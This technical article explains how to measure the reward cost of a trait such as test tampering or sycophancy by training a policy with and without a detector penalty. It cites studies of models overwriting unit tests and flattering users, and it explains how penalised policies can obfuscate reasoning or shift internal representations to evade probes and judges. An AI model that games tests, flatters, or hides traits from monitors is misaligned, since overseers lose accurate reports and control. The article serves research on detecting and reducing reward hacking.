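# Penalising a trait in training to measure its reward cost, and how obfuscation distorts the measurement

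## What it means for an objective to require a trait

AI systems trained with rewards often develop habits their developers did not ask for. A coding agent might alter the tests that grade its work, or a chat model might flatter its users. Sometimes the score depends on such a habit, meaning that no version of the system could score as high without it. Other habits are by-products of training that the system could lose without scoring lower. In penalised training, developers distinguish between these cases by training the system once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty for the habit, then measuring how much less reward it earns with the penalty. If the habit is a by-product, they can train it away without lowering the score. If the score depends on it, further training on the same score will keep encouraging the habit, so they may have to change what the score measures.

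### Policies, rewards and detectors

The training method is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong, describes the procedure for a chat model. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward, a single number that may combine several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

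A reward usually stands in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives two standard examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (short automatic checks on what a program does) stands in for working code. In reward hacking, the policy exploits this gap by earning reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several known ways for a coding agent to do this, including modifying or deleting the tests. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, the agent works in a folder where it can edit the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes even frontier models raising their scores by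 changing tests or scoring code.

A trait here means any property of a policy's behaviour or reasoning, such as tampering with tests, that may or may not be needed to earn reward. Many current models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a trait can appear there as well as in the answer. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought.

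To penalise a trait, a developer needs a detector, which is anything that scores the trait during training. It may be a fixed test, such as a check on whether the test file has changed, or a second language model acting as a judge. It may also be a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a judge and a probe on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Their judge, a much larger model from the same family, scored each response from 0 to 10 against a general description of reward hacking. Their probe gave a score between 0 and 1. They converted each score to a yes or no by setting a threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged 5% of innocent samples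 in a validation set.

### Required and correlated traits

An objective requires a trait if no policy in the class under consideration can reach the best reward without it. A trait is only correlated with the objective if training tends to produce it but a policy could drop it without losing reward. Because the distinction depends on what reward a policy could reach without the trait, how often the trait appears in a trained model isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

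Wong and colleagues trained a coding agent, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems, with a reward of 3.0 for passing the unit tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. They left a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests. A correct solution and an overwritten test both earn the 3.0, so a policy that could solve every problem would lose nothing by leaving the tests alone. But Qwen3-4B solved only about 35% of the problems around the point where hacking took over. At that rate, honest attempts earn an average of about 1.05 of the 3.0 points for passing the tests, while a policy that always tampers successfully earns all 3.0. Tampering is therefore a required trait for the class of policies the small model can reach, unless one of them can solve every problem. For a class that includes a perfect programmer, the same trait under the same reward is merely correlated, so the definition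 has to name a class.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Sycophancy increased when the new reward was added, but this does not show that the reward required it, since an answer can also earn a thumbs-up by being right.

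Whether an objective requires flattery depends heavily on who does the rating. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) took answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion, rewrote each answer to be more flattering while trying to hold everything else fixed, and tested which version people and language models preferred. The human majority chose the flattering version about half the time. If votes like those were the reward, a policy that gave up flattery would lose roughly nothing on average, which makes the trait correlated rather than required. Language models acting as evaluators chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. If their votes were the reward, a policy that gave up flattery might well lose reward. This isn't certain, because a better answer without flattery could still beat both versions, and the experiment did not look for one.

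In the second environment that Wong and colleagues built, a medical chat, each patient's question comes with a suggested diagnosis that is right half the time. The reward is 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient. A policy that always follows the patient averages 0.75, while one that always knows the diagnosis averages 1.0 without ever agreeing with a mistaken patient, so it doesn't need that trait. But a policy with gaps in its medical knowledge earns at least 0.5 by agreeing with the patient on questions it cannot answer, and nothing if it gives a different, wrong diagnosis. If every policy in the class has such gaps, the best of them will sometimes agree with a mistaken patient, so the objective does require the trait.

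It may seem odd that training should strengthen a trait the reward does not need. The reason is that training works on the responses the model already tends to write. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this for training on human preferences, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) puts the result in words: the direction in which behaviour drifts depends on a covariance, under the starting policy, between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward. For a trait that is simply present or absent, the covariance can be written out. If a share *p* of the starting model's responses have the trait, then

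covariance = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

The formula gives a positive value whenever responses with the trait score better on average. If a model's warm answers also happen to be its careful ones, training on correctness alone will make it warmer at first, even though cold, careful answers would have scored just as well. The formula compares averages over what the starting model writes, but whether an objective requires a trait depends on the best that any policy in the class can do. A trait's growth during training therefore can't establish that the objective requires it.

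### Penalise, train, compare

To measure a trait's reward cost, experimenters train two policies from the same starting point. One trains on the original reward, and the other on that reward minus a fixed penalty whenever the detector flags the trait. Both are then scored on the original reward without the penalty. Otherwise the penalised policy would lose points merely for being flagged, and the comparison would mix the trait's reward cost with the size of the penalty. In an invented example, if the ordinary policy averages 2.9 and the penalised one 1.4, the measured cost is 1.5. This estimates the trait's actual reward cost, which is the gap between the best original reward attainable with the trait allowed and the best attainable without it.

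Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reward models, the networks that predict which of two answers people will prefer. They retrained the models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with more of an unwanted feature (flattery, length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness) was labelled worse. The average gap between the models' preference for such answers and the human preference fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held up. About half of the excess preference thus seems to have been unnecessary for good performance, at least as measured by that benchmark, but the result gives little evidence about whether the other half was necessary.

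### Why retrain the policy

Training a model twice takes a lot of compute, and it is easier to ask a finished model to stop showing the trait. In METR figures that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts under the original prompt and in 70% when the prompt added a request not to reward hack. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. If a trait survives such a request, the developer still doesn't know how much reward the model would lose without it.

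The more serious alternative is ablation, which means deleting the trait, or the parts of the network that seem to produce it, and measuring the drop in performance. This shows how much the finished model relies on the trait, not whether the objective requires it. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a work on gamma-ray telescope data, makes a similar distinction for inputs. Analysing a finished model shows which inputs it relies on, but only retraining without an input shows how much performance would suffer if that input were unavailable.

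Deleting information from a trained model's input can lower its accuracy much more than retraining the model without that information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs with an uninformative constant. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the degraded ones. The same architecture reached 63.53% when trained from scratch on degraded photographs. Removing the pixels therefore lowered accuracy by 76 points without retraining, but by only 13 with it. Most of the original drop came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) notes the same confound when researchers delete parts of a network instead of parts of its input.

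Hooker and colleagues also built a toy problem in which the right answer was known in advance. Only four of the sixteen inputs carried information about the label, but all sixteen shared a source of noise. A linear model fitted to all of them uses the twelve uninformative inputs to help cancel the noise, so its accuracy soon falls if those inputs are removed without retraining. If the model is retrained after each removal, its accuracy holds until all twelve are gone and the informative inputs start to be removed, which shows that the task did not require the twelve inputs even though the original model relied on them.

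We can make the same mistake with policies. If a coding agent spends hundreds of training steps learning to tamper, training puts little pressure on it to get better at programming. If we then block the tampering, the agent will score poorly, which makes tampering look more necessary than it is. If we instead penalise tampering from the start, training pushes the agent to look for another way to earn the reward, and it may recover some of the lost score by solving problems. The reward cost is the loss that remains after that search.

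Deletion can also remove too little. In the experiments of *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model had picked up an unwanted behaviour from training examples framed as warnings against it. Switching off four internal features associated with the behaviour in the finished model left its rate at 88%, while fine-tuning with features switched off brought it to 0%. These figures are tentative because they come from one preprint and a handful of features. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) had already reported that when researchers knock out one attention layer of a language model, another increases its effect and makes up part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that the network repairs itself, and attributes the effect to opposing components that were already coupled in the intact model. On either account, the drop after a deletion does not reliably show how much the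 deleted part contributed.

### The naive reading and its premise

The obvious interpretation is that the objective required the trait if the penalised policy earns less of the original reward than the unpenalised policy, and did not require it if the penalised policy earns as much. In the second case, the developer could do without the trait without losing reward.

In the corresponding experiments on images, Hooker and colleagues noted that when accuracy holds after pixels are removed, the pixels may have been useless to the model, or the same information may survive elsewhere in the picture. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) focuses on this second possibility: a retrained model fits whatever information the removal left behind, so its accuracy can be surprisingly high. Even so, the experimenters blank out the pixels themselves and know exactly which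 ones are gone.

A penalty does not guarantee that the policy loses the trait. It lowers the reward for flagged behaviour, and training determines how the policy changes in response. The naive reading therefore depends on the unstated assumption that the policy no longer has the trait by the end of the penalised run. The comparison is between a policy with the trait and one without it only if that assumption holds.

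That premise can fail, because a policy can also avoid the penalty by keeping the trait in a form that the detector does not flag. The reward then stays high because the policy still has the trait, and a trait that the objective requires appears unnecessary.

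## Defining the reward cost of a trait

To measure how far a hidden trait distorts the result of a penalised run, we first need to define the number that the run should estimate. It depends on two properties of a policy π. J(π) is the policy's original reward, averaged over the training tasks and the randomness in its responses. T(π) is the true amount of the trait, regardless of what a detector would report. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) scores a behaviour as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, so the average score is the rate at which the behaviour occurs. With this scoring, T(π) for a coding agent that edits tests is the share of tasks in which it edits them.

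The reward cost of the trait is

c = max J(π) − max J(π) subject to T(π) = 0

The first maximum covers every policy in the class, while the second covers only those that never show the trait, so c cannot be negative. It is positive if the trait is required and zero if the trait is only correlated with the objective.

In an invented example, a coding agent earns one point for each task whose tests pass, and it can honestly solve 80% of them. It can also edit the tests, which turns half of its failures into passes. It can't tell in advance which solutions will fail, so it has to edit the tests every time to get the full benefit. The best policy with the trait therefore has T = 1 and J = 0.90, and the best policy without it has T = 0 and J = 0.80. The reward cost of editing tests is 0.10.

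### Allowing a little of the trait

A language model assigns some probability to every possible response, so even a very well-behaved one has a T slightly above zero. It is more practical to ask what the policy loses if it may show the trait at a rate of at most ε:

c(ε) = max J(π) − max J(π) subject to T(π) ≤ ε

Plotting c(ε) against ε gives a cost curve. It starts at c when ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows, because a looser limit allows every policy that a tighter one does. It reaches zero once the limit is loose enough to allow the best policy. In the test-editing example, an agent that edits the tests in a random half of the tasks earns 0.85, so c(0.5) = 0.05, and the curve is a straight line from 0.10 at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 1.

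*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best reward attainable under a limit is a concave function of the limit, which makes the cost curve convex. Intuitively, this is because a policy can mix two others. If one policy earns 0.90 with a lot of the trait and another earns 0.80 with none, tossing a coin between them gives the average reward with the average amount of trait. The best policy at that intermediate limit must do at least as well. Each further cut in the trait therefore lowers the reward by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. For example, going from 10% to zero lowers it by at least as much as going from 30% to 20%.

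### From a constraint to a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process is a problem of maximising reward while limiting another quantity. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states. In each state the policy picks an action, which brings some reward and leads to the next state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. The constrained version also tracks a second quantity, here the trait, and caps its expected total.

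Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so practitioners usually fold the cap into the reward. They choose a weight λ ≥ 0 and maximise

J(π) − λT(π)

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this by subtracting λ times the penalty from the reward at every step, so a standard algorithm can train the policy. Their method also adjusts λ during training until the policy meets the cap, whereas a basic penalised run keeps λ fixed.

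With a penalty of λ, the agent that always edits the tests scores 0.90 − λ, while the honest agent still scores 0.80.

| λ | Penalised score, always edits | Penalised score, never edits | Winner | Winner's original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | always edits | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | always edits | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie | 0.80 or 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | never edits | 0.80 |

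The winner changes at λ = 0.10. Below that value, the best policy pays the penalty and carries on editing.

An agent that edits in half the tasks scores 0.85 − 0.5λ. This ties with the other two at λ = 0.10 and loses to one of them at every other value, so no fixed penalty reliably produces it. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the general mistake the "scalarization fallacy": even with the optimal λ, maximising the combined reward usually fails to recover the best policy under the cap, because that policy may need to randomise. It makes an exception for caps close to the highest or lowest attainable value. This exception covers a developer who wants none of the trait, and in the example the honest policy scores highest at any λ above 0.10.

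### λ as the price of a little more of the trait

J*(ε) is the highest original reward attainable with T(π) ≤ ε. Maximising J − λT means choosing the ε that maximises J*(ε) − λε. If the curve is smooth at the best ε, the slope of J* there equals λ, because a slightly larger ε raises J* by as much as it raises the penalty λε. The optimal λ for a given limit is therefore the reward gained per unit of trait when the limit is loosened slightly. Economists call this a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same interpretation to a system that answers questions by searching a network of linked facts on a budget. The multiplier on search steps is the accuracy the system would gain if the budget allowed one more step on average.

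In the test-editing example, the reward cost per unit of T is 0.10. One unit is the difference between never editing and always editing, so editing the tests in one more task out of a hundred adds 0.001 to the average reward. Now suppose the agent sees the test results before deciding whether to edit. It needs to edit only in the 20% of tasks it failed, and it still earns 0.90. The total reward cost is still 0.10, but the reward cost per unit of T is now 0.50 because the agent gets the same benefit from a fifth as much editing. A penalty of 0.20 per unit of T would make never editing the best policy in the original version, but not in this one.

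To get the reward cost from the price, we add up the price over the whole range, from none of the trait to as much as the best policy uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation small enough to solve exactly. A factory maximises profit under a cap on carbon emissions, set at 30% of its uncapped emissions. The cap lowers its best total profit from 273.0 to 186.4, a cost of 86.6. It removes about 73 tons of emissions, and the price of emissions at the cap is 1.20 per ton. Multiplying that price by the tons removed gives roughly 88, which slightly overstates the loss, as expected, because the price rises as the cap tightens. The estimate is this close only because the price barely changes over that range. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) limits predictions of this kind to small changes.

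### When the price reading holds

Paternain and colleagues proved that the penalised and constrained problems have the same trade-offs, provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the cap, ε. If ε is above zero, a policy without the trait stays below it. The theorem doesn't cover ε = 0, the case that defines c, because T is never negative and so no policy can be strictly below the cap.

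Whether the multiplier at zero is a single number depends on the shape of the curve. In the test-editing example it is not, because every λ from 0.10 upwards makes honesty optimal. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that in problems with such kinks any valid multiplier is an upper bound on the price, and suggests using the smallest one. If a developer trains with λ = 5 and the trait disappears, they can conclude from λ alone only that the price near zero is at most 5.

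In other problems the curve may be so steep near zero that no finite λ removes the last of the trait. A short argument limits how much can remain. Suppose the policy that maximises J − λT shows the trait at rate *t*. It scores at least as well as the best trait-free policy, which pays no penalty, so its advantage in original reward must be at least λ*t*. But that advantage can't exceed c. Hence

*t* ≤ c/λ

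With c = 0.10 and λ = 2, the trait can remain in at most 5% of tasks. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves similar bounds, in which a reward gap is divided by the penalty weight, for constraints on how often a policy may exceed a budget. The c/λ bound holds only at a true optimum and when the penalty is on the trait itself, and choosing λ for a real run involves more than this calculation.

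### Why neural policies only approximate it

The theorem by Paternain and colleagues covers policies that can choose any probability distribution over actions in every state, but a neural network can represent only some of these. They show that the resulting gap between the constrained and penalised problems grows at most in proportion to the network's approximation error. In a small test, an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and the shortest route used the unsafe bridge. They required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The gap widened when they made groups of neighbouring squares share the same behaviour, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also caution that commonly used networks often can't approximate every distribution.

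The mixing argument fails if no single network can reproduce the coin toss between two policies. The cost curve may then bulge above the straight line that joins them. A policy on the bulge can be the best one under its own limit and still score lower than one of the other two at every λ, so no λ yields the best policy for that limit. The theory for language models does not yet rule this out. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves guarantees for training a language model under a constraint but leaves policies defined by a network's parameters to future work, because the problem can then be non-convex.

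Details of the training algorithm can also make the effective penalty weight differ from the λ in the code. GRPO, a common method for language models, samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each relative to the group average, usually dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. If all the responses earn the same original reward, the penalty is the only source of spread, and the division cancels λ, so a tiny penalty affects training as much as a large one. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the reward and penalty were added before this rescaling, a weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. When they were combined after rescaling, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

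Many language-model runs include KL regularisation, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that the value of the best penalised policy then varies smoothly with λ. To see the effect on the example, treat each task as a single choice between editing the tests, worth 0.90 on average, and leaving them alone, worth 0.80. With a KL weight of β, the best policy satisfies

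odds of editing = odds in the reference model × exp((0.10 − λ)/β)

If the reference model edits in half of tasks and β = 0.02, the best policy edits in 50% of tasks at λ = 0.10, about 8% at λ = 0.15 and under 1% at λ = 0.20. The rate falls gradually as λ rises, rather than switching abruptly as in the table, and never reaches zero.

### The cost at the optimum and the cost in a finite run

So far c has been a difference between two optima, but an experimenter has only two trained policies. Call a run's shortfall the amount by which its final original reward falls below the best attainable, with the trait allowed for the unpenalised run and without it for the penalised run. Then

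measured cost = c + shortfall of the penalised run − shortfall of the unpenalised run

The factory simulation, which uses the emissions cap in place of a ban, shows both errors. Without the cap, a learning algorithm reached a profit of 257.8, which is 15.2 below the true best. With the cap, it reached 178.4, which is 8.0 below the true best. The measured cost was 79.4 and the true cost was 86.6, even though the capped policy emitted less than it was allowed to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes part of the shortfalls to cutting each simulation off after 100 steps. Each run was repeated ten times, and the difference of 7.2 between the measured and true costs is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance could account for much of it.

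In harder problems the errors can be larger than the cost. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while penalising motor force, using several fixed values of λ. Their humanoid earned a reward of 617.1 with no penalty and 1151.8 with λ = 0.1, at almost the same motor force, so the measured cost is about −535. Since c can't be negative, the unpenalised run must have stopped at least 535 below the best attainable reward. Their swimming robot lost almost a third of its reward at λ = 0.00001 while using more force than it did with no penalty, which also looks more like variation between runs than a cost of using less force.

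Exploration is one reason for such shortfalls. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while penalising it for unwanted behaviour, and tried seven penalty weights for each behaviour. When they penalised only looking away from a marker, every weight brought the behaviour within the limit, and many of the agents still navigated well, so they lost little reward by avoiding it. Stepping in lava was, in their words, "much more in the way of the main task". Once they penalised it too, only 2 of 49 combinations of weights gave an agent that obeyed both limits and performed well. With a third penalty, for running out of energy, none of 343 did. A good policy may still exist within those limits. Roy and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of choosing fixed weights, and they point out that current deep reinforcement learning algorithms can't guarantee finding the best policy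 even for a correctly specified reward.

The measured reward cost also depends on the starting model, because training works on the responses that model already writes. If the model sometimes solves a hard problem honestly, the penalised run can build on those successes. If it almost never does, the run may end with far less reward than the same network could achieve, which would overstate the trait's reward cost. More training helps only if the policy keeps finding better responses. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that methods that adjust λ during training are guaranteed to reach the optimum in the limit of infinite data.

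The choice of policy class affects both c and how well it can be measured. A developer could define the class as every policy that training can reach from a given model in a given number of steps. The shortfalls would then be small by definition, but c would apply only to training of that length. A broader class, such as every policy the network can represent, would give a c that also holds for longer training, but a single pair of runs would be weaker evidence of its value.

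If the penalised policy keeps the trait in a hidden form, it can end above the trait-free best, and its shortfall is then negative.

### Original reward and intended performance

Reward cost measures a change in the original reward, which may differ from what the developer wanted. In the test-editing example, the developer wants working programs. Both agents solve 80% of the problems, but the agent that edits the tests passes them on 90%, while the honest agent passes on 80%. Banning the edits lowers the original reward by 0.10 without changing intended performance, because the lost points all came from programs that did not work.

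Banning a reward hack is meant to lower the original reward somewhat, since a policy that gives up the hack loses the points it gained that way unless it can earn them honestly. A large c then means that the flawed reward function gives many points for cheating, which is a reason to fix the reward function rather than keep the trait. Performance on the intended task may even improve, for instance if an agent that can no longer edit the tests puts that effort into its programs instead.

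Original reward can also differ from what the designer wants without any cheating. Tessler and colleagues penalised motor force to make the robots' motors last longer, which a reward for movement doesn't measure. A robot that uses less force and moves less far earns less of the original reward, but it may be closer to what its owner wanted.

A trait can also have zero reward cost even though removing it harms users. Suppose a developer penalises long explanations in a model that is rewarded only for correct final answers. The model may keep its full reward while its answers become much less useful to a student. To detect this loss, the developer would have to measure intended performance separately, for example by running hidden tests on programs the model writes or by asking students what they had learned.

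## Setting up a penalised training run

The measurement compares the reward of a policy that has the trait with the reward of one that should have lost it. Before training, experimenters need to decide what counts as having the trait and how to test for it without relying on the detector.

### Defining the trait

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier blog post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, defines test tampering using three checks on each response: whether the code passes all the real tests, whether the model wrote its own version of the test function, and, if so, whether the code passes that version. A response counts as reward hacking if it passes the model's version and fails the real tests. Running the code settles all three checks, so the label does not depend on a judge or a probe.

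Small differences in how the trait is defined change T(π). After training without a penalty, the model in the post reward hacked on about 79% of evaluation problems. On another 14% it overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. T(π) is therefore about 0.79 if the trait is passing by means of overwritten tests, and about 0.93 if it is overwriting them at all. The reward cost should be about the same either way, because overwriting adds no reward when the code already solves the problem. But under the narrower definition, the policy can keep overwriting tests without penalty whenever its code is correct, which maintains the habit.

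Many traits have no such test. In the medical chat, Wong and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-235B, compare each response with the physician's reference answer and with the diagnosis the patient suggested. In a blinded check of 50 responses, human labels matched the model's 96% of the time. They also used Qwen3-235B as the detector in most experiments. The labels are still fairly independent of the detector, because the model had the reference answer only when labelling. Using a different model for each role would be safer, because a response that misleads Qwen3-235B in one role might mislead it in the other.

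Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, counted a response as deceptive only if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicted it. They chose this narrow definition to avoid ambiguity, and built a dataset of about 65,000 examples that include such text. In one, a log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. GPT-4o labelled the trained policies' answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. At that level of agreement, a lying rate of a few percent is hard to distinguish from zero.

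Some traits come in degrees. In a third environment, where the model writes short biographies, Wong and colleagues counted a response as hallucinating if fewer than 20% of its claims were supported and its score for detail exceeded 0.70. They chose these limits after looking at the scores in their baseline runs. A policy can cross a limit while barely changing, so recording the underlying scores as well as the label is useful.

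### Choosing the detector

If a ground-truth test exists, using it as the detector puts the penalty exactly where the trait is. But the label is then no longer independent of the detector, so a flaw in the test would affect both the training and the evaluation. Experimenters who train on their best label need another one to check the result. Most developers have no such test for the traits that worry them. Wong and colleagues had one because they built the loophole themselves, and they used it mainly to produce reference runs. They also flipped some of the labels at random to simulate detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy whose mistakes follow no pattern that a policy could learn.

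A judge needs only a written description of the trait, so it is easy to adapt. Wong and colleagues' judge prompt explained how the task was graded and what reward hacking is, but did not mention the loophole, so it suits a developer who suspects a flaw without knowing where it is. Performance varies a lot between tasks. On samples collected before the penalised runs, Qwen3-235B flagged 67% of the hacks in the coding task but only 14% in the medical chat, with a false positive rate of about 3% in both. Judges that return whole-number scores also allow only coarse thresholds. For one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, even the strictest usable threshold flagged 11% of innocent samples, above the 5% target.

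A probe requires access to the network's activations and a set of labelled examples. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on outputs from three unpenalised coding runs, and it flagged 92% of the hacks in held-out samples. A second probe, trained on general examples of deception from other tasks, flagged 51% at its standard threshold. The experiment requires unpenalised runs anyway, so their outputs can be used to train the first kind of probe, though it may miss forms of the trait that did not appear in those runs.

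Any detector's true and false positive rates should be measured on samples from the task itself. In the coding task, the deception probe's threshold meant to flag 5% of innocent samples flagged 9.6%, and the one meant to flag 10% flagged almost 40%. The validation set also has to be large enough. Cundy and Gleave set their probe's threshold using about 300 examples, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of one in a thousand from zero.

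### Choosing what to score

The detector can score the policy's actions, its final output, its chain of thought or its activations. Actions are the best choice if the trait is something the policy does, such as changing a file, because a program can often record them without interpreting any text. Flattery and false claims exist only in the final output, so the detector has to score that text.

Scoring the chain of thought can reveal a plan that the answer doesn't show. But a penalty on the reasoning rewards the policy for changing its reasoning, even if its behaviour stays the same. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties failed to stop reward hacking and led to obfuscated reasoning. They also cite work suggesting that penalties on outputs alone can affect the reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought, so their own results cover only outputs and activations.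 When a model does reason in text, leaving the reasoning out of the penalty keeps it available as separate evidence, though not as proof.

If the penalty uses a probe on activations, the probe can read them from the policy in training or from a frozen copy of the original model that processes the same text. With a frozen copy, the policy can lower the score only by writing something different. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, training can also lower the score by changing how the network represents the same text. Cundy and Gleave report probe scores from the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues used those of the model in training, which they consider more realistic for large training runs. For measuring a reward cost, a frozen copy has the advantage that the policy can't hide the trait by changing its internal representations, but it requires running a second model.

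### Penalty, screening or gradients

The penalty can be a fixed amount for every flagged sample, or it can grow in proportion to the detector's score. With a proportional penalty, even weakly suspicious samples lose a little reward. This gives the policy more information about what lowers the detector's score, whether that is losing the trait or hiding it.

Screening removes flagged samples from the update. In an invented group of four responses to one coding problem, one solves the problem, one overwrites the tests, and the other two compile but fail the tests. With the same rewards as before (3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling), the first two earn 3.5 each and the others earn 0.5 each. GRPO compares each response with the group's average, which is 2.0, so without any intervention the tampered response is 1.5 above average and becomes more likely. With a penalty of 3.0, it earns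 0.5 against an average of 1.25 and becomes less likely. With screening, the average of the remaining three is 1.5, the honest solution becomes more likely, and the tampered response has no direct effect on the update.

With screening, a false positive only loses a sample, whereas with a penalty it pushes the policy away from an innocent response. Screening also gives the policy less reason to learn what the detector flags. However, screening never lowers the reward for the trait itself, so any sample with the trait that passes the screen keeps its full reward. So does related behaviour that the definition leaves out, such as overwriting the tests on a problem the model has solved. In some of the runs by Wong and colleagues, that behaviour kept growing and led to reward hacking. Heavy screening also shrinks the batch, which gives the samples that slip through more influence.

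The penalised objective in the definition of the reward cost, J(π) − λT(π), describes training with a penalty rather than screening, so the bound *t* ≤ c/λ on how much of the trait can remain has no equivalent for a screened run. Experimenters who screen should keep the rest of the update comparable, which is why Wong and colleagues still applied KL regularisation to the screened samples.

Passing gradients through the detector works only if its score is a differentiable function of the network's activations, as a probe's is. Training then calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights to lower it. With a penalty, the policy learns only from the reward each sampled response earned. The gradient adds information about which changes in the activations would lower the score, whether or not they change the behaviour. This speeds up learning, but it also means training can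 lower the score directly without removing the trait. In earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite, training this way shifted the models' representations away from the probe, and *Steering RL Training* avoided the method. An experimenter who wants to know what a policy can earn without a trait has little reason to use it.

### Setting the size of the penalty

A penalty works only if a response with the trait earns less on average than the alternative. Let R_trait be the original reward for a response with the trait, and R_alternative the average original reward for what the policy would do otherwise. If the detector flags trait-bearing responses with probability p and each flag costs P, such a response earns R_trait − P with probability p and R_trait otherwise. Its average is R_trait − p·P, so the condition is

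R_trait − p·P < R_alternative

or equivalently p > (R_trait − R_alternative)/P.

Suppose the trait earns a reward of 1, the alternative earns 0.1 and the penalty is 1. For training to favour the alternative, the detection rate p must be above 0.9. If the detector flags 85% of responses with the trait, those responses still earn 0.15 on average, which is more than 0.1, so training keeps reinforcing the trait. Doubling the penalty lowers the required p to 0.45. With a penalty below 0.9, even a perfect detector would not be enough.

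False positives also charge the alternative. If the detector flags a share f of trait-free responses, they lose f·P on average, and the condition becomes

(p − f)·P > R_trait − R_alternative

In the example, a false positive rate of 5% raises the required p from 0.9 to 0.95. A detector that flags responses with and without the trait equally often can't satisfy the condition, however large the penalty is.

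*Steering RL Training* explains a failed run with this kind of arithmetic. The simulated detector was 90% accurate, and the penalty was 3.0, equal to the reward for passing the tests. A response that overwrites the tests then averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, while a wrong answer earns 0.5. In the post's calculation, a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average for tampering to −0.10.

Wong and colleagues make a more favourable comparison for the same detector. At a solve rate of 35%, an honest attempt averages about 1.25 after false positives, well above the 0.8 for tampering. The two calculations differ because they assume different alternatives to tampering. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so honest attempts have to average more than tampering on each problem. On a problem that the model solves with probability *s*, an honest attempt averages 0.5 + 3*s* − 0.3, which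 exceeds 0.8 only if *s* is above 0.2, so tampering still earns more reward on harder problems.

The table applies the condition to the true and false positive rates that Wong and colleagues report for their coding task. It assumes the worst case, a problem the model never solves, where overwriting the tests raises reward by 3.0. The last column gives the average penalty on a trait-free response, f·P, when P is the smallest sufficient penalty.

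| Detector | p | f | Penalty must exceed | Charge on trait-free responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, strict threshold | 0.13 | 0.008 | 24.6 | 0.2 |
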